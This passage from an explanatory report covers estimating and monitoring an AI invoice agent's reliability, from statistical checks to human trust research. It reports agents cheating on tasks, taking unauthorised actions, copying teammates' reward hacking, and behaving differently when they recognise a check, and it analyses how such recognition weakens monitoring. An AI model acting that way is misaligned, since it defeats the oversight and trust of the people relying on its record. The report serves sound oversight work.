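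The invoice company could watch for this by rerunning a fixed set of old invoices every week. It would first have to measure how much an unchanged agent's answers vary, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan calls this a null test. In a 2023 comparison of two OpenAI models, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. If the invoice agent changes 3% of its entries without an update, a 4% change after an update is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

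Changing a setting can have as much effect as changing the model. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering test questions, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates have this effect. But if a company turns down its agent's reasoning to save money, the agent's old record may no longer apply.

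Replacing the model is an even bigger change. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

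These percentages would not carry over directly to an accounts department, where fewer tasks may offer a shortcut. They are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the two Google models is far too large to be noise, so one model's record is clearly not a good guide to another's just because they share a developer.

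Newer models are not always better behaved. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, which scored 14.1%. But the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

A company that switches models can still give the old record some weight, for example by counting each old verdict as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is one tenth, 100 passes count as ten. With a uniform prior, the expected error rate then rises from 1.0% to 8.3%, and new verdicts will soon outweigh the old ones. The right fraction depends on how much of the agent stays the same. If the company keeps the software that looks up suppliers and changes only the model that reads the invoices, it could reasonably discount the verdicts on supplier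 names less than those on amounts.

### New kinds of task

An unchanged agent may also start to receive unfamiliar work. People tend to carry their beliefs about a system from one task to another, but the company can choose explicitly how much results on one task should count when it estimates reliability on another. It could keep a separate record for each kind of invoice, or combine all the verdicts into one error rate. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each kind its own estimate, starting from what is typical of the others.

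In the table, the reviewer has checked 450 invoices and failed nine (2%). For partial pooling, the reviewer starts each kind of invoice with a prior worth 50 checks at that rate (one failure and 49 passes), then adds the verdicts for that kind.

| Kind of invoice | Checked | Failed | Error rate from its own record | Error rate with full pooling | Error rate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
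| Goods | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Utilities | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Credit notes | 40 | 4 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Foreign currency | 10 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The estimate for goods hardly moves, because 300 verdicts outweigh a prior equivalent to 50. The ten foreign-currency invoices barely affect the estimate for that category, which is sensible, since ten passes are weak evidence that the system makes no errors on them. The prior's effect on the estimate for credit notes is in between. Four failures in 40 could partly be bad luck, but they are a good reason to check more credit notes.

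Using a weight of 50 means assuming the tasks are similar enough that their true error rates typically differ from the 2% average by about two percentage points. With a weight of 10, the estimate for credit notes would be 8.4%, and with a weight of 500 it would be 2.6%. A hierarchical model can estimate the weight from the records, but four kinds of invoice provide little information about it, so the company would still have to rely on judgement.

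That judgement matters most for the kinds of work with the fewest verdicts. With a uniform prior and no pooling, ten passes on foreign-currency invoices give a 95% upper bound of 24% on the error rate. With partial pooling, the bound falls to about 5%. Nearly all of that drop comes from assuming that foreign-currency invoices are like the rest. If only they require the agent to convert an amount, its success with electricity bills is largely irrelevant and the higher bound is safer.

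Separate records also help when the mix of work changes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of ordinary invoices and 10% of credit notes wrong. If a product recall raises the share of credit notes from 5% to 20%, the agent's overall error rate rises from about 1.5% to 2.8%, although it handles each kind of document as well as before. With only a combined record, the company might conclude that the agent had got worse. Combined figures can also hide a real change. In an early run of Kaplan's tests, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, even though two of them had clearly shifted.

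An agent's past results can stop predicting its future ones when its surroundings change, even if the work stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after they saw a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

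Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents cheated. So an agent's record from working alone may be a poor guide to how it will behave in a team. Vaid's results also suggest that the invoice company should be careful about where it stores failed work, because other agents that can read it may copy what the reviewer rejected.

### Detecting drift

An agent's error rate can also drift without any obvious event, perhaps because suppliers gradually adopt a new invoice format. A simple response is to give older verdicts less weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the company multiplies its running totals of passes and failures by 0.99 before it adds each new verdict. The latest verdict counts fully, the one 100 verdicts earlier counts for about 37%, and the whole record never counts for more than 100 full-weight verdicts.

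Suppose an agent fails ten of its first 1,000 checks, spread evenly, and then its error rate rises to 5% and it fails five of the next 100. The full record gives an error rate of 1.4%. A forgetting factor of 0.99 gives 3.5%, which is much closer to the current rate. But with that factor, the company can never become very confident in a good agent. By the rule of three, even an endless run of passes would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, because the weights of past verdicts never add up to more than 100. A factor of 0.999 would eventually lower the bound to 0.3%, but the estimate in this example would be only 1.6%, so the company would be slow to notice the change.

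#### CUSUM charts

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is designed to detect a recent jump in the error rate. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The reviewer keeps a score that rises with each failure, falls with each pass and never drops below zero. When the score reaches a set level, the reviewer investigates.

The likelihood ratios determine the points. For an agent that is either sound, with a 1% error rate, or defective, with a 20% error rate, about 14 passes offset one failure. A failure therefore adds 14 points and a pass subtracts one. The table shows a run of 22 verdicts, with the alarm set at 20 points.

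| Verdicts | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 passes | 0 |
| 1 failure | 14 |
| 10 passes | 4 |
| 1 failure | 18 |
| 6 passes | 12 |
| 1 failure | 26 (alarm) |

If the agent had passed 100 checks before this run, the score would still have started at zero and the chart would look the same. The full record would contain three failures in 122 verdicts, and with a uniform prior the expected error rate would be only 3.2%. Because the score can't fall below zero, an old clean record can't hide a new problem. The chart also helps to date the change. The score last left zero at the first failure in the run, so the company should start by rechecking the payments made from about then.

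With these settings, a sound agent sets off a false alarm about once every 1,240 verdicts on average. If an agent's error rate jumps to 20%, the alarm goes off after about 11 verdicts. If the rate rises to 5%, it takes about 72. A company that processes 1,000 invoices a month and checks one in ten can expect a false alarm about once a year. It would notice the jump to 20% in about three days and the rise to 5% in about three weeks. A higher alarm level would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

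An alarm is a reason to look for a cause, which may lie outside the agent. The mix of invoices may have changed, or the reviewer may have become more attentive after the first failure.

#### Tests that allow repeated looks

Ordinary significance tests raise too many false alarms when people repeat them as results come in. A 5% false alarm rate applies to a test run once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A reviewer who repeats the test after every verdict risks a false alarm each time, and with enough repetitions one is almost certain.

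Always-valid sequential tests remove this problem. One version works like a bet against the claim that the agent's error rate is at most 1%. The reviewer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 20 after each failure and by about 0.808 after each pass, which are again the likelihood ratios for the defective agent against the sound one. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.808, or 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower error rate, the stake shrinks on average. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that if the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The reviewer can therefore check the stake after every verdict and reject the claim as soon as it reaches 20.

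In the run above, the stake falls to 0.53 after three passes and rises to 10.6 with the first failure. Ten more passes reduce it to 1.25, and the second failure raises it to 25. The reviewer can reject the claim at that point, seven verdicts before the CUSUM alarm. But if the agent had first passed 100 checks, the stake would have fallen to less than a billionth, and the three failures would still have left it far below its starting value.

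The betting test therefore works well when the company starts it on the day of an update, to check whether the new version is as good as the vendor claims. A CUSUM chart is better for detecting a change that might come at any time, although it will eventually give a false alarm. Clustered errors weaken the guarantees of both methods.

### Systems that can recognise a check

All these methods assume that the agent behaves the same way on checked and unchecked invoices. If it can tell them apart, its record may show only how it behaves on the checked ones.

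Suppose one agent always verifies a supplier's bank details, while another does so only when it recognises that it is being checked. If the second agent recognises every check, both will always pass. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million passes would not help the reviewer tell which agent the company has.

If an agent recognises only some checks, the others can still reveal a fault, but they provide less evidence than if it recognised none. If the second agent skips verification on 1% of the invoices it thinks nobody will check, and recognises 90% of checks, the fault will appear in only 0.1% of checks. The agent has a 90% chance of passing 100 checks in a row, compared with 37% if it could not recognise checks at all. To rule out a fault this common with 95% confidence, the reviewer would need about 3,000 clean checks instead of 300.

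Current AI models can tell tests from real use to some extent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of AI activity into tests and real use. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest. All three companies have since released newer models.

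Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what the models can do when prompted, but not whether they do it unprompted during ordinary work or act on it. Many of the tests were also standard benchmarks, which may be easier to recognise than a reviewer's check of a real invoice.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models that said they were being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In other experiments, researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its willingness to comply with harmful requests changed, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. But Kaplan cites one study in which models' statements that they were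 being tested made little difference to their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In Kaplan's own experiments, the most test-like questions revealed as much drift as the others.

Reading a model's written reasoning offers limited reassurance that it doesn't think it is being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate may be higher.

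A system can behave differently in tests and in real work without any intent to deceive. The company's test invoices might all have round amounts and invented suppliers, and the agent might handle these better than real invoices. The reviewer would then overestimate its reliability on real work.

#### What random checks repair

Unannounced random checks deal with much of this problem. If the company picks invoices at random after the agent has finished with them, the agent has no information while it works about which ones a person will check, so its work on those can differ from its work on the rest only by chance. In the example above, an agent that skips verification on 1% of invoices would have a 63% chance of being caught at least once in 100 random checks, if the reviewer can tell it skipped the step.

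This works only if the agent cannot tell in advance which cases will be reviewed. It might notice a delay before certain payments, or learn from past feedback that the reviewer always checks one supplier. The method also fails if the reviewer cannot recognise the fault, as with a verification note that is convincing but false.

Random checks can also miss misbehaviour that the agent rarely has a chance to commit. If the agent would misbehave only on a payment above $1 million, and the company makes one such payment a year, checking one payment in ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it. The company can check every payment of that size instead, but the agent may then learn that large payments are always checked, and the record for those payments will again show only how it behaves when it expects a check.

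Finally, random checks measure how the agent behaves when any invoice might be checked. An agent that can read its instructions or see its past feedback may be able to estimate how often checks happen. If its care depends on the chance of a check, a good record when one in ten invoices is checked does not show how it would behave with no checks. Once the company stops checking, it will have no new verdicts to show whether the agent's behavior has changed.

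## How people and AI agents change their trust after successes and failures

Most reviewers form an impression of an agent from the results they see, rather than calculating a posterior or keeping a CUSUM chart, and that impression influences how closely they check its work. Experiments on how such impressions change seem to conflict. People who report their beliefs step by step update them more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes, but people choosing whether to keep using a system may stop after it makes a few mistakes.

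### Slow updating

Biswas and colleagues found slow updating in their experiment on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. The simulated system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the system answer for them. They then saw the system's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the system was to be right next time.

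Bayes' rule moves a firmly held estimate less than a loosely held one. So before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the system's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 50% and expects to move to 60% after one correct answer is reasoning as if they had already seen two right answers and two wrong ones. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate should then rise ten points after the first correct answer and move in smaller steps as evidence builds up.

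On average, participants moved their estimates only 0.52 times as far as the rule prescribed. In the example, the estimate would rise to about 55% instead of 60%. Psychologists call this conservatism and have studied it since the 1960s. Because the benchmark came from participants' own forecasts, people changed their minds about half as much as those forecasts implied.

The ratio of 0.52 is based on 3,430 updates, fewer than half of the total, because the researchers excluded cases with inconsistent forecasts, such as when someone expected their estimate to fall after a correct answer. Less strict rules gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.49. The ratio may be below 1 partly because the forecasts were rough guesses, and random errors in them would tend to lower it even if people updated perfectly.

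Participants acted on these estimates. An estimate 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the system answer by about 21% at a given level of self-confidence, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14% at a given estimate. Slow updating could therefore lead a reviewer to rely too long on an agent that has got worse, and to keep checking one that has improved. But the simulated system made far more mistakes than a good invoice agent would, and participants learned the right answer every time. Reviewers who rarely see a failure may respond differently.

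#### Carrying beliefs between tasks

When participants carried part of their opinion of the system from one task to the next, their impressions of its accuracy mattered more than its actual accuracy. The system's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect once the researchers controlled for participants' own estimates.

Biswas and colleagues treat this carryover as irrational, arguing that a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task, but that standard seems too strict. The same system did all three tasks, and participants could not know that its accuracy on one did not predict its accuracy on the next. Someone who used partial pooling would also have carried over part of the estimate. Participants did distinguish between the tasks to some extent. Their upward adjustments were about seven points higher when they started travel planning than when they started grammar,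 and nine points higher when they started the image questions.

In this experiment, carrying beliefs from one task to the next was still misleading. Someone who went from image questions to grammar brought expectations from a task with 90% accuracy to one with 30% accuracy. A reviewer could make the same mistake if the invoice agent were excellent at reading amounts but poor at spotting duplicates.

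### Strong reactions to mistakes

The best-known evidence that people overreact to algorithms' mistakes comes from five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) summarises them. Participants had to forecast outcomes such as the success of MBA students or the number of airline passengers leaving US states. Some first watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a person, and others watched both or neither. All participants then chose whose forecasts to rely on. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even when it had been more accurate than the person overall. This reluctance is known as algorithm aversion.

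Researchers have suggested many reasons why people judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes. People may expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, assume that an algorithm cannot learn from its mistakes as a person can, or think that it ignores unusual circumstances. Tariq and colleagues tested a different idea, that people are harsher on whichever method is not the usual one.

In the first of their two experiments, 594 people read about a college that was testing its admissions process on old applications. Some read that an admissions officer had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who never graduated, and others read that an algorithm had. Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were on a six-point scale. Among those told that officers normally did the job, the average rating was 5.01 for the algorithm's mistakes and 4.23 for the officer's. Among those told that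 algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, a gap less than half as large. Some algorithm aversion may therefore fade as AI systems become ordinary office tools. But these participants only read about mistakes in an invented case and were not affected by them.

People also react more strongly when a mistake is obvious. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants were more put off a predictive model by these mistakes than by mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot, and the same was true of a large language model in another experiment. They avoided other people in much the same way after seeing them make blatant mistakes. When the researchers repeated an influential earlier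 study, blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion to algorithms. Some of what looks like prejudice against algorithms may therefore be a general reaction to obvious mistakes.

A reviewer would probably lose more trust in an agent over an invoice total with an extra zero than over a plausible but wrong account code. If so, reviewers could trust an agent that makes a few obvious errors less than one that makes many subtle ones.

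#### Confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how long damage to trust lasts. Participants in a betting game saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. The system was normally right about 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was generally higher when it was right. But for one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with stated confidence of 70% to 100%.

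That group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such run. After the 40th answer, they were still betting less, 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. By then they had largely recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they did 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the other group. They earned less because they bet less.

Participants had good reason to be somewhat cautious and suspect that the system had changed, because a system that is right 70% of the time has only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting five answers in a row wrong. But it then performed normally for 45 answers. Over all 60, it would have been right about 64% of the time instead of 70%. That drop is small compared with the fall of more than a fifth in the later bets, although the bets also depended on whether people still believed the stated confidence.

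A single confident mistake reduced bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. Three reduced them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven or nine reduced them no more than five did. Correct answers with low stated confidence also reduced bets, though by less.

Distrust spread between subjects too. In another version of the game, the system made confident mistakes only on maths questions or only on trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

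### How both findings can be true

A small change in how accurate someone thinks an agent is can reverse their choice to use it. A reviewer who thinks the agent gets 97% of invoices right, and that they would get 96% right themselves, will prefer to use the agent. If a failure lowers their estimate for the agent to 95%, they will prefer to work by hand. Someone who saw only the switch might think the reviewer had lost faith in the agent, even though the reviewer's estimate fell by only two percentage points.

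The half-speed result also averages over successes and failures. Biswas and colleagues fitted a single ratio to both, so participants could have reacted strongly to failures and very weakly to successes. Even under Bayes' rule, a failure changes the estimated reliability of a fairly reliable system more than a success does.

The effect of a mistake on trust also depends on what the person expected. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the system was wrong in 40% of rounds, so no single mistake was surprising. A mistake is much more informative to someone who expected none. For example, a person might be 90% sure that an algorithm never makes mistakes, and think that otherwise it is wrong 20% of the time. One mistake rules out perfection, so the error rate that person expects rises from 2% to 20%. Given those beliefs, the jump follows from Bayes' rule. The problem is the initial belief that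 the algorithm must be either perfect or poor.

Finally, people can react only to mistakes they notice. Biswas et al. and Dhuliawala et al. told participants every time the system was wrong. In ordinary work, a reviewer may notice a few blatant errors and miss many subtle ones. They could then overreact to the blatant errors and trust the agent too much where its errors are subtle.

### Differences between people

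Averages hide large differences between individuals. Guo and Yang sorted 39 participants into three types by the trust each reported in simulated drones over 100 trials. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust responded to the drones' results and gradually settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept rising and falling, while "disbelievers" had very low trust throughout.

The first label fits only loosely, because the researchers' model generally gave failures extra weight, which Bayes' rule does not. The types also depend on the model, since the researchers grouped people partly by how well it predicted their trust. An oscillator may have been responding consistently to something the model left out.

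In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants regularly reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The researchers estimated how quickly each person's trust changed when the search was going better or worse than expected. They called 59.2% of participants ambivalent because their trust changed at similar speeds in both cases. Another 32.6% were pessimistic: their trust fell quickly and rose slowly. The remaining 8.2% were optimistic and showed the opposite pattern.

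Even in the model for the ambivalent group, performance influenced trust nearly three times as much when the search was going badly as when it was going well. But the categories are rough. The optimistic group contained only about four people, and the model for the pessimistic group links better recent performance to lower trust, which is hard to explain.

People also start with different expectations. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants' first estimates of the system's accuracy were 8.4 points higher for each additional point on a five-point measure of willingness to trust automation. Two reviewers might therefore describe the same invoice agent quite differently after seeing the same results. The company should base its estimate of the agent's accuracy on the reviewers' verdicts, not on how much they say they trust it.

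### Early and late failures

Studies disagree about whether a failure damages trust more early in a person's experience with a system or later. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a driving simulator in which the car drove itself along a motorway. They could watch videos but remained responsible for safety and could take control at any time. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half of the participants and late for the other half. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

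The study had only 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a real difference. Its results are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by anywhere from 12 percentage points less to 19 points more than an early one. The early failure also came after two other drives, so these participants already had half an hour's experience of automated driving. The researchers tried to limit this problem by telling them each drive used a different version of the system.

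*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments in which timing did matter. A large error soon after people started using a predictive algorithm caused a substantial and lasting fall in reliance, while one after long use caused a smaller, temporary fall. But timing had no significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. This might explain why timing made no clear difference in the simulator, where drivers could take the wheel whenever they liked. Also, Ebinger and colleagues compared the fall in reported trust, whereas *When Algorithms Err* examined reliance.

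Ordinary updating would also produce a larger reaction to an early failure than to a late one. With a uniform prior, a failure on the first check raises the expected error rate from 50% to 67%, but a failure after 100 passes raises it by only about one percentage point. This difference should not last, because the order of the results does not affect the final estimate. A lasting effect of early errors therefore needs another explanation, possibly that people who lose trust early stop paying attention to the system and miss its later successes.

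Some older studies disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think this is because the studies measured trust differently. In one study, researchers asked people about their trust after the session, when a late failure was still fresh in their minds, and found that late failures did more damage. In another, researchers added up changes in trust throughout the session and found that early failures did more damage. That total included much of the slow recovery after an early failure, but the session may have ended before the researchers could record the full loss and recovery after a late one. Early failures could therefore have looked worse even if both kinds had the same effect.

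### Recovery and repair

In the driving simulator, trust fell as soon as the car swerved but recovered fully within the same drive. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising over the next few minutes. Drivers watched the road more during the failures, then quickly returned to their earlier level of attention.

Trust recovered much more slowly in the betting game, perhaps because bettors saw one answer at a time, while drivers could continuously see the car staying in its lane. Another possible reason is that bettors could lose money by trusting the system too soon, while drivers risked nothing when they rated their trust. The confident mistakes had also undermined the system's confidence as a guide to which answers bettors should believe.

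People who stop using a system may never regain trust in it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, point out that people need new evidence to change their view of a system, but may not get any until they change their behaviour. If the invoice reviewer reacts to a failure by processing every invoice by hand and ignoring the agent's entries, the reviewer won't find out whether the agent has improved.

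#### Apologies, explanations and corrections

An AI agent's apology for a mistake provides little evidence by itself about the agent's reliability, because a language model can write one just as easily whether or not it will repeat the mistake. An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can test it. For example, if the agent reports that it misread an invoice total because of a smudge, the reviewer can check how it read other smudged invoices.

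Ebinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that a failure reduces trust less when people have an explanation for it. They expected drivers with longer experience of the automation to understand a failure better and so lose less trust, but their results did not support this. The longer experience may not have helped because nothing in the earlier driving explained why the car swerved.

Correcting a mistake may not restore trust either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant later dealt with the problem. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule, but those who had seen the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing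 to consult them again.

This loss of trust was reasonable, since the mistake was evidence about the adviser even though it did no harm. Participants did not trust the AI assistant more after it caught the mistake, which is harder to justify. The adviser lost the least trust when the assistant monitored the work automatically, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The adviser was human, so people might react differently when someone else corrects an AI agent's mistakes. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko that suggests later corrections can partly repair trust after a serious error.

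### Prompts to reconsider

A system can also prompt people to reconsider how much they rely on it. Okamura and Yamada tested this with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to rely on the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The drone was 90% accurate in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began. People who inspected the photographs themselves were still right more than 80% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

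In four of the five groups, participants also received a cue if they relied too much on the drone during the storm. The cue appeared when they chose automatic inspection at a checkpoint and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two. The table shows how often each group inspected the photographs manually.

| Cue | Manual inspection in good weather | Manual inspection in bad weather |
|---|---|---|
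| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |

Manual inspection rose slightly in the group that received no cue, but this could have been chance, so a thunderstorm and a reliability indicator together did little to change people's behaviour. It rose significantly in every group that received a cue, and most in the group that saw the written message. Participants who saw the message also told damaged roads from sound ones better than those who received no cue. Their overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 60% without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

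The experiment may exaggerate how much cues improve calibration. The written message came close to telling people that they had made the wrong choice, so some may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone. Participants also never learned the correct answers, which made it hard for them to notice the drone's decline from experience. The analysis covers only 116 of the 194 participants, because the others steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

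This method also requires a system that can detect when its own accuracy has fallen below the user's. An invoice company could use the agent's track record to do this. For example, if the agent has often made mistakes on credit notes, the software could display a message when a reviewer quickly passes several of them. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a tally of how many answers they have verified and how many were right. Okamura and Yamada's results suggest that such a tally may work better if it appears when the reviewer is relying too heavily on the agent, since people may ignore a permanent display.

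### When AI agents check each other

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where they may have to decide how closely to check each other's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* measured this with a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent submits a password made up of all four answers. An agent can pay one of its four coins to check a teammate's puzzle. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, but if nobody submits a password, it eliminates an agent at random. Agents are therefore worse off if they check too much or too little.

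Three of the agents ran on the AI model under test. The fourth followed a script so that the researcher could control when it made mistakes. The other agents never saw these mistakes directly and had to infer them, for example from conflicting answers or a failed password. The table shows the average number of checks per game, including checks on other teammates. The first column is a baseline in which agents remembered nothing from earlier games.

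| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted teammate always right | Scripted teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when their teammate was reliable. The two smaller models changed much less. A mistake in the first game left most models checking more than they did with a perfect teammate, but Sonnet's total number of checks was the same in both cases. Two mistakes after three good games did raise Sonnet's checks, from 2.2 to 2.9 per game, and raised Opus's from 1.3 to 2.5.

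The models also differed in which teammates they checked after a failure. GPT-5.1 directed 7% of its checks at the scripted teammate in the baseline, and 48% after that teammate made one early mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro also concentrated its checks on the teammate that had failed. The two Claude models continued to spread their checks across the team, including teammates that had made no mistakes.

More checking did not make agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every scenario. Nearly all of its agents' deaths came from failing to submit any password. That result depends on the game's rules, which punish delay. An invoice agent that waits a day for a second check usually does much less harm than one that pays the wrong supplier.

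Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Within a few games, the models were checking a teammate with a clean record much less. After a failure, they gradually checked less as the teammate performed well, but by the end of the 11 games most models still checked it more than a perfect teammate. Some extra checking was justified because, with a uniform prior, a teammate with one failure in 11 games has an expected failure rate of 15%, compared with 8% for a teammate with none.

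The timing of failures also seemed to matter, not just their number. When the scripted teammate failed in the first two games, it received 57% of Sonnet's checks in the games it got right. When it failed in the first and fifth games, it received only 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only about ten runs. The paper's explanation is that the agents carried a written summary from one game to the next, and two failures in a row more easily became a lasting description of the teammate as unreliable.

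## When a system should be allowed to act unchecked

Whether a person should check the agent's next invoice depends on the agent's estimated error rate, what the check costs, and how much harm a missed error would do.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose checking an invoice costs $10 of a reviewer's time and always finds any error, and a missed error costs the company $500. If the agent gets a fraction p of invoices wrong, each check prevents an average loss of p × $500. The company should check invoices if p is above 2%, because the average loss prevented is then more than $10.

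For an imperfect check, let s be the chance that it catches an error, L the loss that catching the error avoids, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × s × L > c,

and the break-even error rate is c/(s × L). If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, it rises from 2% to 2.9%. A worse reviewer justifies fewer checks because each one buys less protection for the same $10. False alarms raise the break-even rate further, since someone has to sort them out.

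*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a similar rule for choosing between checks. A more expensive check is worthwhile if catching the extra errors saves more than the check's extra cost. Suppose a senior accountant would catch 95% of errors for $40 per invoice. Using the accountant instead of the 70% reviewer is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than 24% of invoices wrong.

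Reviewers can also choose how long to check each output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error in an AI draft and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is worth the time if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who spends the ideal time on each draft misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts, however often the AI is wrong, because a better AI justifies a shorter check. Improving the AI therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. The exact result depends on how quickly the chance of missing an error falls as the worker keeps looking.

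Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has long applied a similar cost rule to federal payments. An agency may check a sample of its invoices if the cost of checking the sample, plus the projected losses from errors in the rest, is less than the cost of checking everything. In *Payment Processing* (2003), GAO turned down a Defense Department payment office's request to sample some invoices worth up to $500,000, when the normal limit was $2,500. The office's reviewers had found errors in 13.4% of the invoices they checked, but they had chosen those invoices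 by judgement and counted only the first error on each. GAO concluded that this figure was not a valid basis for projecting losses on the unchecked invoices.

### Expected value or a cautious bound

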